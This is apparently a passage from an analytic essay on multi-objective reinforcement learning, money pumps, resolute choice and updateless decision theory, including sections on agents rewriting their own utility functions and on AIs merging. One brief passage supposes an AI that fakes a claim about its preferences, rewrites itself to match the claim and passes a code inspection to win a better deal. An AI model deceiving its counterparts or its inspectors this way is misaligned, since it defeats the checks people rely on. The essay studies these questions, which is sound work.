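The problem appears when the policy is recalculated from partway through an episode. A planner that searches ahead from its current state and maximises u of the expected future return will choose 4/9 after tails. Further training can have the same effect. If engineers restart episodes from the tails state for extra practice, and score each one as a complete episode, the table's entry for tails will change from 8/9 to 4/9. A planner can avoid this if it also stores the probability of reaching its current state and the average contribution of the episodes that go elsewhere.

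A random starting state raises the same issue, because Rodriguez-Soto proves that it is equivalent to adding an earlier state that leads at random to each possible starting state. Heads and tails could therefore be two starting states instead of the results of a toss. An agent trained on its average return over both would choose B with probability 8/9 in the tails state, while an agent trained to do as well as possible from each would choose it with probability 4/9. Either policy could be called "the best policy", so the designer has to specify which one the agent should learn.

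### Learners that choose one step at a time

Some learning algorithms routinely recalculate the best action at every step. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Q-learning that estimates a vector of future returns for each action and applies the utility function in each state to choose an action.

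Their task is a two-leg space flight, out to another planet and back. On each leg the ship can take an indirect route, which is slow but safe, or a direct route, which is faster but succeeds only 90% of the time. It can also teleport, which takes no time but succeeds only 85% of the time. The agent should be as fast as possible while completing at least 88% of its trips. Like the earlier limits on averages, this is an SER objective. Ding and colleagues list the results of every deterministic policy, and these are the four without teleporting:

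| Outward leg | Return leg | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| Direct | Direct | 81% | 12.6 |

Every policy that includes teleporting succeeds less than 88% of the time, so the best deterministic policy is to go out directly and come back indirectly. But once the ship has survived the outward leg, the direct route home succeeds 90% of the time, which appears to meet the limit, and it is faster than the indirect route. The learner therefore always plans to return directly, and can then meet the limit only by going out indirectly. Its average time is 19.9 instead of 14.5.

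This is sophisticated choice, and it goes wrong because the agent ignores other branches. Remembering past rewards does not help, because the agent earns nothing for success until it gets home. It needs to know how many other trips failed on the way out, and it does not.

The learner found the best policy in only one of 20 runs. When Ding and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate to make its estimates more stable, it settled on the 19.9 policy in all 20. They then tried three remedies, again with a falling learning rate:

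- Subtracting a point for each failed trip led to the best policy in all 20 runs. The algorithm tracks average past rewards, so the penalty told it how often the outward leg fails. When an extra state delayed the failure, the learner went back to the wrong policy.
- An algorithm called MOSS estimates how often the agent reaches each state and what it earns in the episodes that miss it, which is the information Machina's agent needs. It also succeeded in all 20 runs, but failed in all 20 on a variant of the task with different travel times. Its estimates included episodes in which the agent was only exploring, so it underestimated how often its intended policy would reach the second planet.
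- Committing to a complete policy at the start of each episode led to the right one in all but one run, across every version of the task.

The last method removes the choice at the second planet, but it has to compare every deterministic policy. This task has nine, and a task with three actions and ten states would have 59,049. For larger problems, Ding and colleagues recommend looking at policy-gradient methods, though they did not test any. These methods adjust the whole policy together to raise its score, measured from the start.

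## Can the agent be exploited?

An agent that predictably changes its plans may pay twice, once to adopt a plan and again to abandon it. Decision theorists call a series of trades a money pump if the agent accepts every trade and ends up with less than it could have kept for free. The best-known money pumps work against agents with circular preferences, but agents that violate independence can also be money-pumped.

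### Two trades with a naive agent

Let the mining company face the coin toss from the previous section, with the same u. It gets (5,0) on heads. On tails it is due to get A, which is also (5,0), but a trader can give it B, which is (0,4), instead. Suppose for now that the company can't randomise. The trader makes two offers:

1. Before the toss, the trader offers to replace A with B on tails. The price is 0.1 units of the first mineral, payable only on heads, since B would leave the company with none of that mineral.
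2. If the coin lands tails, the trader offers to change B back to A for another 0.1 units.

| Offer | SER score if the company refuses | SER score if it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 2.236 | 2.979 |
| After tails | 2.000 | 2.214 |

The 2.979 comes from an average return of (2.45, 2), and the 2.214 from a guaranteed (4.9, 0). A naive company accepts both offers and finishes with (4.9, 0) whichever way the coin lands. If it had refused to trade, it would have had (5, 0) either way.

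The pump works even if the company knows from the start that both offers are coming. Before the toss, the best available plan is to buy B and then refuse to switch back, so the company buys B. After tails, it switches back anyway. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, requires the victim to have this knowledge, because even a perfectly rational agent can lose money to a trader who knows more.

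The trader could charge much more, up to about 3.6 units on heads and almost 1 unit on tails. But each toss allows only one round of trades, because the company prefers A once the coin has landed. The fees are also small compared with the quarter of its planned score that the company loses by switching back.

An ESR agent with the same u refuses the first offer, which would lower its score from 2.236 to 2.107.

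If the company can randomise, these two trades no longer guarantee a loss. After buying B, it would buy A back only about 55% of the time if the coin landed tails, because a mixture of (4.9,0) and (0,4) scores higher than either alone. Measured from the start, this strategy scores 2.90, well above the company's initial 2.236.

The trader can still exploit the company by selling it changes in probability. Suppose the company will get A on heads, while on tails it will get B with probability 4/9 and A otherwise. Before the toss, it would prefer the probability of B on tails to be 8/9. Agreeing to give the trader 0.1 units of A on heads in return for this change raises its score from 2.915 to 2.985. If the coin lands tails, the company prefers 4/9 again. It will agree to give up 0.1 units of whichever mineral it then draws to change back, since this raises its score from 2.631 to 2.966. The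 company ends up with its original probabilities but loses 0.1 units of a mineral in every case.

### What the trader needs

The pump requires a naive agent, a trader who can make offers both before and after the toss, and no binding commitment in between.

The timing matters because no SER agent accepts a certain loss in a single decision. If the trader offered both trades as one package before the toss, the company would compare (4.9,0) with (5,0) and refuse. More generally, a package that leaves the agent with less in every case lowers its average return, which lowers its SER score whenever u is increasing.

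A binding contract for B would also stop the money pump, since the company could not switch back after tails. A resolute company would refuse the second offer even without a contract, but resoluteness has drawbacks, which are discussed in the next section.

A sophisticated company refuses the first offer. It predicts that it would buy A back after tails, so accepting would mean (4.9,0) for certain, which scores less than the (5,0) it already has. It avoids the fee but still misses the plan it likes best. It would therefore give up as much as 3.6 units on heads for a binding offer, under which it gets B on tails and cannot switch back.

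### Charging for commitment

A trader can use this willingness to pay to build another pump. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, describes one that works on agents who reason backwards from their later choices. Suppose the company is due to get B on tails but can switch to A for free after the coin lands. Before the toss, the trader offers to remove the option to switch for 0.1 units of whichever mineral the company gets.

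The company predicts that it would switch, so it expects refusing the offer to give (5,0) for certain, which scores 2.236. Accepting gives (4.9,0) on heads and (0,3.9) on tails, which scores 2.962, so the company pays. But if it had refused the offer and then not switched, it would have had (5,0) on heads and (0,4) on tails without paying.

The trader could take up to 44% of everything the company digs up before the offer stopped being attractive. If the company can randomise, it would pay at most about 5.6% to fix the probability of B at 8/9, because the 4/9 it would otherwise choose later is less harmful than the choice it would make if it couldn't randomise.

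The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* originally described sophisticated agents as immune to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in a comment that such agents can pay for something they could have kept for free, which is the usual definition of being pumped. The author agreed and added a correction.

Calling the company a victim may seem odd, because the commitment is worth buying given how the company will behave after tails. A problem gambler might likewise pay a casino to ban them. But the company, unlike the gambler, has no temptation to overcome and needs protection only from its own considered preferences.

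Gustafsson's main argument does not involve a trader. Before the toss in the coin tree, the company prefers the plan to take B, but after tails it prefers A. Whichever plan it follows, at some point it follows that plan while preferring another available one. If rational agents never do this, and rational preferences never force an agent to act irrationally, then the company's preferences are irrational.

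This argument needs fewer assumptions than the one against the usual choices in Allais's problem. People who make those choices need not prefer A to B when the two are offered alone, so Gustafsson must also assume that they would pay something for an option they prefer, and that they prefer a lottery with better prizes at the same odds. The argument against the SER agent needs neither assumption, because that agent does prefer A to B alone and reverses the preference when they are part of a larger lottery.

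### Lower expectations for everyone

SER can also lead to a loss that involves no fees, as Gustafsson shows in the paper on prioritarianism that supplied Alice's gamble. In his Case Two, a fair coin determines which of two choices a decision maker faces on behalf of Alice and Bob. With square roots, and with his constants set at δ = 0.75 and ε = 0.25, the choices are:

| Coin | Equal outcome | SER score | Unequal outcome | SER score |
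|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 0.25) | 1.914 |
| Tails | (1, 1) | 2 | (0.25, 2) | 1.914 |

An SER agent takes (1,1) both times, so Alice and Bob each have an expectation of 1. Taking the unequal outcome both times would have given each of them an expectation of 1.125 and raised the SER score, calculated at the start, to 2.121. The agent's choices therefore leave both people with lower expectations, even though supporters of SER recommend it because it respects ex ante Pareto.

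Case Two is not a money pump, because nobody loses for certain. Whichever way the coin lands, (1,1) leaves one person better off and the other worse off than the unequal outcome would have.

Sophistication makes no difference in this case. Foresight helps an agent by changing its earlier choices, but here the coin toss comes first and each choice ends the episode, so naive and sophisticated agents both compare 2 with 1.914. If there were an earlier decision, foresight could even commit the agent to a loss. A sophisticated agent would accept a certain (1.05, 1.05) in place of the whole tree, although each person's expected return from the tree would be 1.125 if the agent took the unequal outcomes.

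One objection is that the unequal plan isn't really available, since the agent knows it won't follow the plan. Gustafsson replies that only the agent's own rule for choosing prevents it from doing so, and that the example is meant to assess that rule.

Gustafsson's calculation leaves out randomising, which an SER agent would want to do here. After either result, the agent's best choice is to take the unequal outcome with probability one-third, for a score of 2.021. This reduces the loss but doesn't remove it, since both expectations rise to about 1.042, still well below 1.125.

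An ESR agent with the same square roots also takes (1,1) both times, leaving both people with an expectation of 1. But it scores the equal plan at 2 and the unequal plan at 1.914 from the start, so it never preferred the unequal plan. Its ranking of the plans violates ex ante Pareto, as does its refusal of Alice's gamble, but the agent does not hold itself to that principle. The SER agent satisfies ex ante Pareto in each decision but violates it over the whole sequence.

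Gustafsson sees no good reason to accept ex ante Pareto for single choices but reject it for plans, and concludes that the usual argument for preferring the ex ante view to the ex post view fails. That seems right for agents that reconsider after the coin lands. But an agent that carries out the plan it liked best at the start would accept the unequal outcomes and give each person an expected 1.125.

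### What a money pump proves

Gustafsson draws the strongest conclusion, that anyone whose preferences violate independence is irrational. He does not claim that money pumps are a practical way to make money. If people notice that they are being exploited and change their preferences, Gustafsson thinks they have learned the lesson. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Risk* likewise treats the money as incidental. For Schwarz, the problem is that the agent follows a dominated strategy, one that is certain to turn out worse than another it could have followed.

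Some critics reply that such arguments prove too much, because an endless series of offers seems to trap even an expected utility maximiser. Suppose a trader keeps offering a little more money. Each offer looks worth accepting, but anyone who accepts them all has to give all the money back and pay a penalty. Gustafsson answers that an agent with foresight can't be required to accept every offer, since it would see at the first one that this ends badly. It will have to stop somewhere and forgo a larger gain, which is different from paying for something it already had.

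Other philosophers doubt that losses over a sequence of trades show an agent to be irrational. Isaac Levi held that these arguments are valid only when the agent makes all its choices at once. On that view, neither pump counts against SER, because an SER agent never accepts a certain loss in a single decision. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006), rejects Levi's reasoning but also denies that the arguments show the constraints they are used to defend to be inherently rational. If so, an agent that expects to meet clever traders may have a practical reason to satisfy independence, but its preferences need not be defective if they violate it.

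In AI safety, the question is usually whether capable agents will come to satisfy the axioms, since developers want competent systems and an agent that repeatedly loses money to traders is incompetent. Thornley doubts that they must, objecting that the so-called coherence theorems contain nothing about losses and that money pumps rest on assumptions about how the agent chooses that may be false of an artificial agent.

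In Thornley's main example, which concerns completeness, an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them, so a small improvement to one would not make the agent prefer it. A trader might lead the agent from one option to the other and then to a worse version of the first. The agent can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley argues that, if the agent has foresight and transitive strict preferences, this policy never requires it to act against a preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a similar rule by Petersen that protects agents with incomplete preferences, and concludes that rational agents need not maximise expected utility.

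An SER agent, whose preferences are complete, can't avoid exploitation this way. In the two-trade pump, the company has turned down a certain (5,0) by the time the coin lands tails. Its remaining options, (0,4) and (4.9,0), both score less than (5,0), so Thornley's policy would forbid both.

Thornley also objects that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness. The arguments for stronger forms of independence, such as the one in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, do assume it, but the pump that charges for commitment needs only the reversal between A and B. Thornley's criticism therefore weakens the general prediction that advanced agents will maximise expected utility, but it doesn't show that an SER agent that chooses naively or with foresight is safe from exploitation.

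There are other reasons to doubt the prediction. The agent may rarely meet a trader who knows its preferences and controls its options at the right moments. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also cites work by Laibson and Yariv on how competitive markets protect people who don't maximise expected utility. In the coin example, one trader could charge 3.6 units for a change of plan, but rival traders would presumably undercut one another until the fee was close to zero. But competition would not stop the company from switching back to A, which accounts for most of its loss.

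Satisfying independence can also have drawbacks. The same paper cites an argument by Bales that behaving like an expected utility maximiser can have significant drawbacks and bring only limited benefits. If the mining company's results accumulate over many days, replacing SER with ESR would end the pumping, but the company would then choose A every day and never mine any of the second mineral.

*On The Independence Axiom* argues that satisfying independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding money pumps. An agent that gives up Hammond's consequentialism can still carry out its plans, which leaves the trader with nothing to sell it after the toss. The examples best support this more modest conclusion. They show that a naive SER agent loses to a trader who makes offers at both times, and that a sophisticated one loses to a trader who sells commitments. Concluding that SER itself is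 irrational also requires assuming that an agent ought to judge each later choice afresh, which defenders of SER can deny.

### No direct test yet

No published experiment appears to have tried to pump a multi-objective learner in this way. The nearest is *Profit is the Red Team* (2026), which tests AI agents against an opponent that learns to exploit them for profit in economic interactions. The opponent probes the agent and adapts to what it reveals, rather than working through a fixed list of attacks. The researchers then turned successful attacks into rules for the agent's prompt, which blocked many of those attacks and greatly improved the agent's results. The study concerns strategic exploitation in general, not violations of independence, but it suggests that a trader would not need to know u in advance, because it could make offers over many episodes and learn which ones the agent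 accepts.

There is little evidence from people either. Gustafsson cites Arkes and colleagues' finding that people do not let themselves be pumped continuously. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* asked whether anyone had used Allais's problem to pump people in real life, and a brief search found no such experiments.

A test on artificial agents would be simple to build, since the coin tree needs only a few extra actions for accepting or refusing the trader's offers. The results should depend on how the agent chooses:

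- A planner that assumes it will carry out its current plan, and then plans again after the toss, should fall for the two-trade pump.
- The value-based learner that Ding and colleagues tested on the space flight takes its own later choices into account. It should refuse the first of the two trades but pay the trader who sells commitment.
- A policy trained as a whole from the start, with the trader's offers included in training, should learn to buy B and refuse to switch back.

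## Would the agent bind or rewrite itself?

A sophisticated SER agent will pay a trader to stop it from changing its plan. An agent that can edit its own program doesn't need the trader. Before the coin toss, it could delete its ability to reconsider, or swap its utility function for one that still ranks the original plan higher after tails. Either change would raise its score from 2.915 to 3, measured from the start. It could also leave its program alone and carry out the plan, as defenders of resolute choice recommend.

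### Keeping to the first plan

In his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, the philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) uses this theory to argue that an agent can violate independence without losing anything.

In the two-trade pump, if the mining company is resolute, it buys B before the toss and then refuses to switch back, so it gets the plan it wanted for a single fee. The trader who sells commitments gets nothing, because the company will choose B on tails anyway.

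A resolute agent that knows about a series of offers in advance won't accept them if doing so is certain to leave it with less than it could have kept, because that plan would score lower from the start.

Garrabrant's couple, Alice and Bob, are resolute in this sense. They would choose Boston over Atlanta because Bob's preference for Boston is stronger than Alice's for Atlanta. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like much more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. Since this chance already gives Bob a lot in expectation, they agree on Atlanta if the offer doesn't come.

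Suppose the offer falls through, and someone will let them switch to Boston for a penny. A couple who decided afresh would pay. Alice and Bob decline because they are content with Atlanta. They still give weight to the worlds in which Bob got the job, although they know they aren't in one. Garrabrant thinks that even if they had never discussed a fallback, they could work out what they would have agreed to and do that.

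In a comment on the 2026 post, Thornley raises a dilemma from Gustafsson's work. A resolute agent may prefer to do something else when the time comes to carry out its plan. If it sticks to the plan anyway, it acts against its own preferences, which seems irrational. If it has changed its preferences to fit the plan, its resolve can't be used to defend the preferences it started with. The post's author replies that a preference about the whole course of events never has to change. This reply is close to Machina's view that risks already borne still count, and it helps only if branches that didn't occur can matter to a later choice.

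Another commenter says that giving up Hammond's consequentialism means the agent passes over an option it could have had and would have liked better. A third answers with Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver will give the traveller a lift only if the traveller will pay $100 on reaching the city. Someone who considers only what can still happen won't pay once there, so the driver leaves them behind, and they would want to become someone who pays.

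The hitchhiker example makes a good case for binding yourself in advance, but it gives an SER agent less reason to stick to its plan after tails. The traveller who pays is alive because they are the kind of person who pays, whereas an agent that chooses B after tails has received nothing in return. Its plan was better only when scored over both heads and tails.

Gustafsson distinguishes two ways an agent could avoid acting against its preferences. Under the Constraint Approach, the agent makes itself unable to depart from its plan. Under the Revision Approach, adopting the plan changes the values of the outcomes, so that following the plan is best at every later step. He objects that the Constraint Approach requires an opportunity to bind oneself, which many decision trees don't contain. The Revision Approach requires the moral value of an outcome to depend on which plan someone had adopted,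 which he finds implausible.

Neither objection rules out a self-editing machine. If the machine can change its code before the toss, it has an opportunity to bind itself within the decision tree. And if u describes what a mining company wants, rewriting u changes the machine's goals without changing the moral value of anything.

### Updateless decision theory

*On The Independence Axiom* also quotes a 2022 comment in which Garrabrant attributes the axiom to a hidden assumption. According to Garrabrant, every known argument for utility assumes that once you observe something, you stop caring about the worlds where the observation went differently.

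Updateless decision theory (UDT) drops this assumption. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* presents it as a response to dynamic inconsistency. An updateless agent uses its starting beliefs to choose a policy that covers every observation it might make, then follows that policy rather than revising those beliefs and choosing again.

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, came to it partly through doubts about independence. In 2009, Dai argued in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* that the axiom makes sense when an agent is unsure which possible world is real, since only one is, but makes less sense when the agent is unsure where it is within a world, since the different places all exist and can affect one another.

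In Dai's example, someone copies you while you sleep. You and your copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, button B gives you vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to have a vaccine that works, so you press C, and so does your copy. No fixed utility for "I get vaccine A" explains this choice, because the value of getting vaccine A depends on what happens in the other room.

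Vladimir Nesov replied that the same is true of all uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can in effect trade. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two agents will exist, and each could produce either one unit of what it wants or three units of what the other wants. Before the toss, each can expect half a unit if both would serve themselves, and one and a half units if both would serve each other. A sceptic in the same discussion denied that giving something up in one branch can gain anyone anything in another. Nesov proposed choosing a whole strategy at once, and Dai wrote up UDT about two months later.

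However, choosing whole strategies is compatible with independence. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes UDT as always maximising expected utility according to the agent's original beliefs. One commenter on the 2026 post argues that an updateless agent may seem to violate independence in a single choice, but satisfies it when choosing between policies. In the coin tree, an updateless ESR agent takes A after tails, as an ordinary ESR agent does. Updatelessness would keep an SER agent to its plan, but Alice and Bob need a separate reason, such as fairness, to score plans by SER.

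The post's main example has a similar weakness. It comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with Ole Peters, and features an agent that maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. The post's author calls this agent naturally resolute, but commenters pointed out that agents that satisfy independence also keep to their plans. When bets multiply wealth, the growth-maximising agent also makes the same choices as an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth, and that second agent satisfies independence. The author maintains that the two agents choose differently for other kinds of bet.

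"Tiling" is an agent's ability to preserve its own properties over time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions for tiling under several versions of UDT. The agents in the paper maximise expected utility, so the results do not cover an SER agent with a nonlinear u.

### Two AIs that merge

An agent might also be built to violate independence because its builders disagree. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) likened AIs that want to cooperate to companies, which can either trade or merge. Merging avoids the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts, and two AIs might merge by handing their resources to a new AI. Dai first suggested that the new AI should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, but then found a problem, which *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) sets out.

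One AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another wants to fill it with staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for example if they fight a destructive war or split the universe equally. A merged AI that simply added their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was tiny. The AI with the less promising goal would foresee this and refuse to merge.

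Dai says that each AI should insist on a chance of success close to 50%. The merged AI would then have to prefer a 50% chance of pursuing each goal to pursuing either one for certain. No expected utility maximiser has that preference, so the two AIs would merge only into an agent that violates independence.

In Dai's second example, different beliefs lead to a similar result. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and each try costs $1. Both value the contents at 3 and the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would pay to try its own guess, which it values at 2.7. An AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance and value it at 1.35, so it wouldn't try either. Knowing this, the original AIs would refuse to merge.

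In a later discussion, someone proposed that the paperclip and staple AIs toss a coin they both trust, then build an AI that cares only about the winner's goal. The finished AI would satisfy independence, and only the agreement between its builders would include a preference for the coin toss.

The loser has every reason to back out once the coin has landed. Participants in a 2025 discussion of merging agents considered a remedy in which both AIs watch the new one being built, check its code, and then shut down and hand over their resources. One participant objected that an AI could falsely claim that it would be furious without a larger share, then rewrite itself to make the claim true, pass the inspection, and get a better deal.

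### The weights behind the best plan

The SER agent could also turn itself into a maximiser of a weighted sum. Let K again be the set of average returns it can attain, and let v* be the one with the highest utility. K is convex, meaning that it contains any mixture of its points. Suppose u is differentiable at v*.

1. Take any other average return v in K. If the agent follows the policy for v with probability t and its best policy otherwise, its average return is v* + t(v − v*), which is also in K.
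2. No point in K has a higher utility than v*, so u can't increase as t rises from zero.
3. The rate at which u changes at t = 0 is ∇u(v*) · (v − v*), which therefore can't be positive.
4. Write w for the gradient ∇u(v*). Then w·v ≤ w·v* for every v in K.

The plan that is best under the nonlinear u is therefore also best for an agent that maximises w·v. The policy-dependent reward described earlier used the same gradient, but the designer had to recalculate it whenever the policy changed. A rewritten agent would calculate w once and keep it.

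In the coin tree, v* is (25/9, 16/9). The slope of √x is 1/(2√x), so

w = (1/(2 × 5/3), 1/(2 × 4/3)) = (0.3, 0.375).

With these weights, A scores 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 and B scores 4 × 0.375 = 1.5, so the rewritten agent is indifferent between them after tails. By its new scoring, choosing B with probability 8/9 is no better than choosing A every time, which would lower the original score from 3 to 2.236. The original agent must therefore add a tie-breaking rule, and only that rule specifies the 8/9 probability. In the constrained task, the right penalty likewise made several options tie, including some that broke the limit.

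Ties like this occur when the best plan has to randomise between options. If the mixed mine yielded (3,3), the company's best plan would be to choose it outright. The weights would then be 0.289 for each mineral, and the mixed mine would score 1.73, compared with 1.44 for A and 1.15 for B, so a rewritten company would need no rule for ties.

The derivation fails if the agent can't randomise. With the original mixed site, which yields (2,2), a company restricted to the three pure options would choose that site. The gradient there gives both minerals a weight of 0.354, so A scores 1.77 and the mixed site 1.41. A company that rewrote itself to maximise this weighted sum would therefore prefer A to the mixed site, even though the weights were derived from the mixed site. No other positive weights would rank the mixed site first either.

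The utility function u doesn't have to be concave, but it needs a gradient at v*. If u is concave but has a kink at v*, suitable weights still exist, but they have to be found another way. For example, under min(x,y), the best mixture of A and B gives 20/9 of each mineral, which is at a kink, and weights of 4/9 and 5/9 make A and B tie. If u has a jump, there may be no best policy, and therefore no v*.

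This also applies to Dai's AIs. Suppose the merged AI would succeed 90% of the time if it tried to make paperclips and 80% of the time if it tried to make staples. If the two AIs agree to maximise the product xy of their chances of success, they do best by choosing the goal with a fair coin, which gives them chances of x = 45% for paperclips and y = 40% for staples. The gradient of xy is (y, x), so the weights are 0.40 for paperclips and 0.45 for staples. Trying for either goal then scores 0.36. The AIs could therefore merge into a maximiser of a weighted sum after all, if a fair coin breaks the tie.

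The arrangement is fragile. If the merged AI discovered that its chance of success with staples was 81%, staples would score 0.3645, so the AI would never make paperclips. The paperclip AI should therefore insist on tossing the coin before the merged AI can learn anything new.

A participant in the 2025 discussion argued that merging agents should want a deal that can't be improved for one without hurting the other, and that every such deal maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. The agents can merge without a coin flip where the boundary of the possible deals is curved, but may need one where it is flat. The original poster replied that real agents can't arrange just any merger. For example, someone entering a marriage wouldn't hand all the decisions to their spouse, even if the spouse promised to weigh both people's interests correctly, because nothing would enforce the promise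 later.

Dai has also warned that easy merging could pressure other agents to become expected utility maximisers. They might rewrite themselves to join a winning coalition, or to defend themselves against one, before they understood what their utility functions should be. The post's author thought that merging depends more on having goals that others can read than on maximising expected utility. A neural network might maximise a utility function that nobody else can inspect, which would make it a poor candidate for a merger.

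### Weights that remember the start

After the SER agent rewrites itself, it satisfies independence. It needs no memory of other branches, and engineers can train it with standard methods, because w·G is the total of an ordinary numerical reward. Anyone who predicts that capable agents will end up maximising expected utility could count this agent as a success for that prediction.

But an agent that had always maximised 0.3x + 0.375y would have those weights whatever circumstances it started in, whereas the SER agent's weights depend on the beliefs and options it had when it rewrote itself. Suppose several copies of the SER agent, all with the utility function √x + √y, rewrote themselves in different circumstances, and each now faces the choice between A and B after tails.

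| Situation when the agent rewrote itself | Weights | Score of A | Score of B | Choice after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and tails equally likely | (0.300, 0.375) | 1.50 | 1.50 | B with probability 8/9 |
| Heads 80% likely | (0.250, 0.559) | 1.25 | 2.24 | B |
| Even chance that the episode ends with (0,4) before the toss | (0.316, 0.354) | 1.58 | 1.41 | A |
| Tails has already come up | (0.300, 0.375) | 1.50 | 1.50 | B with probability 4/9 |

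The second copy resembles Alice and Bob. It had an 80% chance of getting plenty of the first mineral, so it chose the second as its fallback. The third copy had a good chance of getting the second mineral early, so it chose the first as its fallback. The first and last copies have identical weights and differ only in how they break ties.

An observer who saw only one of these agents, choosing from one set of options, might take it for an ordinary reward maximiser. The observer could detect the violation of independence only by comparing the plans the agent would make in different circumstances.

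A rewritten agent can also choose poorly by its original utility function when it meets an option it didn't foresee. Suppose that, after the rewrite, A turns out to yield 5.1 units on tails instead of 5. This raises A's weighted score to 1.53 and breaks the tie, so the rewritten agent always takes A. Its average return is (5.05, 0), which the original utility function u scores at 2.247. An agent that kept u and recalculated its plan from the start would lower the probability of B only from 0.889 to 0.870, and would score 3.002.

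The rewritten agent overreacts because a weighted sum has no diminishing returns. The sum's weights correctly measure the value of a small change to the average return, but switching from usually taking B to always taking A is a large change. An agent that expects surprises would do better to keep the original utility function and enough information about the other branches to recalculate its plan from the start.

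Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) deals with a related problem, in which an updateless agent's starting beliefs stop it from acting on what it learns. In its example, an AI thinks humans are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The AI will soon find out which they value. But under each hypothesis, utility also depends on what the AI would have done in the world where the other is true.

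At the start, the expected value is 100 for making rainbows in both worlds, 90 for making puppies in both, and 95 for giving each world what its humans value. An updateless AI therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that humans value puppies.

Demski's solution is to treat the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. If they can't agree, the AI learns in the ordinary way. Otherwise it maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over this default. In the example, neither hypothesis can gain without a loss to the other, so each world gets what its humans value.

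Demski notes that a bargained policy always maximises expected utility under some "fair" set of starting beliefs, though not the AI's honest ones. The fair beliefs here are about 47% for rainbows and 53% for puppies. At those odds, all three policies have the same expected value, 94.7. As in the coin tree, the right policy is optimal under the fair weights, but it isn't the only optimal one.

One commenter thought the AI should just make rainbows, since they take fewer resources and it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world they are in. Demski replied that this would be right if humans wanted a half-and-half mixture. If the odds instead describe uncertainty about what humans want, the bargain protects humans whichever hypothesis is true.

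### Objections to a privileged starting point

A resolute agent has to judge its plans from some particular moment, and Gustafsson argues that any choice of moment is arbitrary. The first event in a decision tree is first only because someone drew the tree that way, and a larger tree could always start earlier. In the table, the choice changes what the agent does after tails. An agent that judges its plans from before the point where the episode might have ended early always takes A, while one that judges them from just before the toss usually takes B.

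One of two less arbitrary starting points that Gustafsson considers is the first choice each agent ever faces. In Case Two, where a coin toss comes before a choice between equal and unequal outcomes, suppose Alice makes the choice on heads and Bob makes it on tails, and neither has made a choice before. Each starts counting after the toss and picks the equal outcome. Together they carry out the plan that gives both a lower expectation.

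The other candidate is the beginning of time, which would be the same for everyone. But some people might never have existed, and a person probably has no level of well-being in a history where they never exist. These people's expected well-being at the beginning of time may therefore be undefined.

A commenter on the 2026 post makes a similar complaint, that resolute choice needs a special time for fixing the strategy. In a simple model that time can be the start of the game, but the real world has no such starting point. The definitions used in reinforcement learning have the same problem. Rodriguez-Soto observes that researchers have defined solutions to multi-objective problems almost exclusively by averaging over the starting states.

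The natural starting point for a self-editing agent is the first moment when it could rewrite itself. Knowing this helps predict what the agent will do, but it doesn't answer Gustafsson's question of why that moment should matter to anyone later. It also doesn't help a developer who installs a new agent after every toss, because each new agent will start from its own position, like Alice and Bob in Case Two.

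*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* offers a more promising answer. It treats keeping to the plan as cooperation with your past self, which is separate from decision theory. The starting point is then the date when someone made the commitment. This supports Alice and Bob if they agreed on Atlanta before they heard about the job. It is less convincing in Garrabrant's other version, where they never discussed Atlanta and have only a hypothetical agreement.

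Gustafsson's second charge is that a resolute agent knowingly ignores the worse off. With the earlier numbers for Case Two, it chooses (2, 0.25) over (1, 1) after heads. Alice gains 1 and Bob loses 0.75, which leaves Bob badly off, and no uncertainty remains that could excuse the choice. A defender can say that the agent gives priority to people with low expectations at the start. Gustafsson answers that once everyone knows how the coin landed, there is no good reason to care what people could have expected beforehand.

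Bob has the same complaint about Atlanta. When the offer falls through, Bob loses both the job and Boston, and the only compensation is having had a chance at the job. One of Garrabrant's commenters pointed out that Bob would still be happier in Boston, and that the agreement only adds the drawback of upsetting Alice by going there. Another suggested that a fair couple would do more for whichever partner had the worse luck, which would favour Bob.

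Garrabrant replies that the example is about the couple's preferences, not either partner's. The first commenter doubts that a couple has preferences in the relevant sense. On this view, the couple has a rule for making joint decisions, which may be sensible even though it would be irrational as one person's preferences. Calling it a kind of rationality invites people to think that it refutes the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It is harder to describe an SER agent this way if its objectives are speed and energy use, because these don't represent individuals with preferences of their own.

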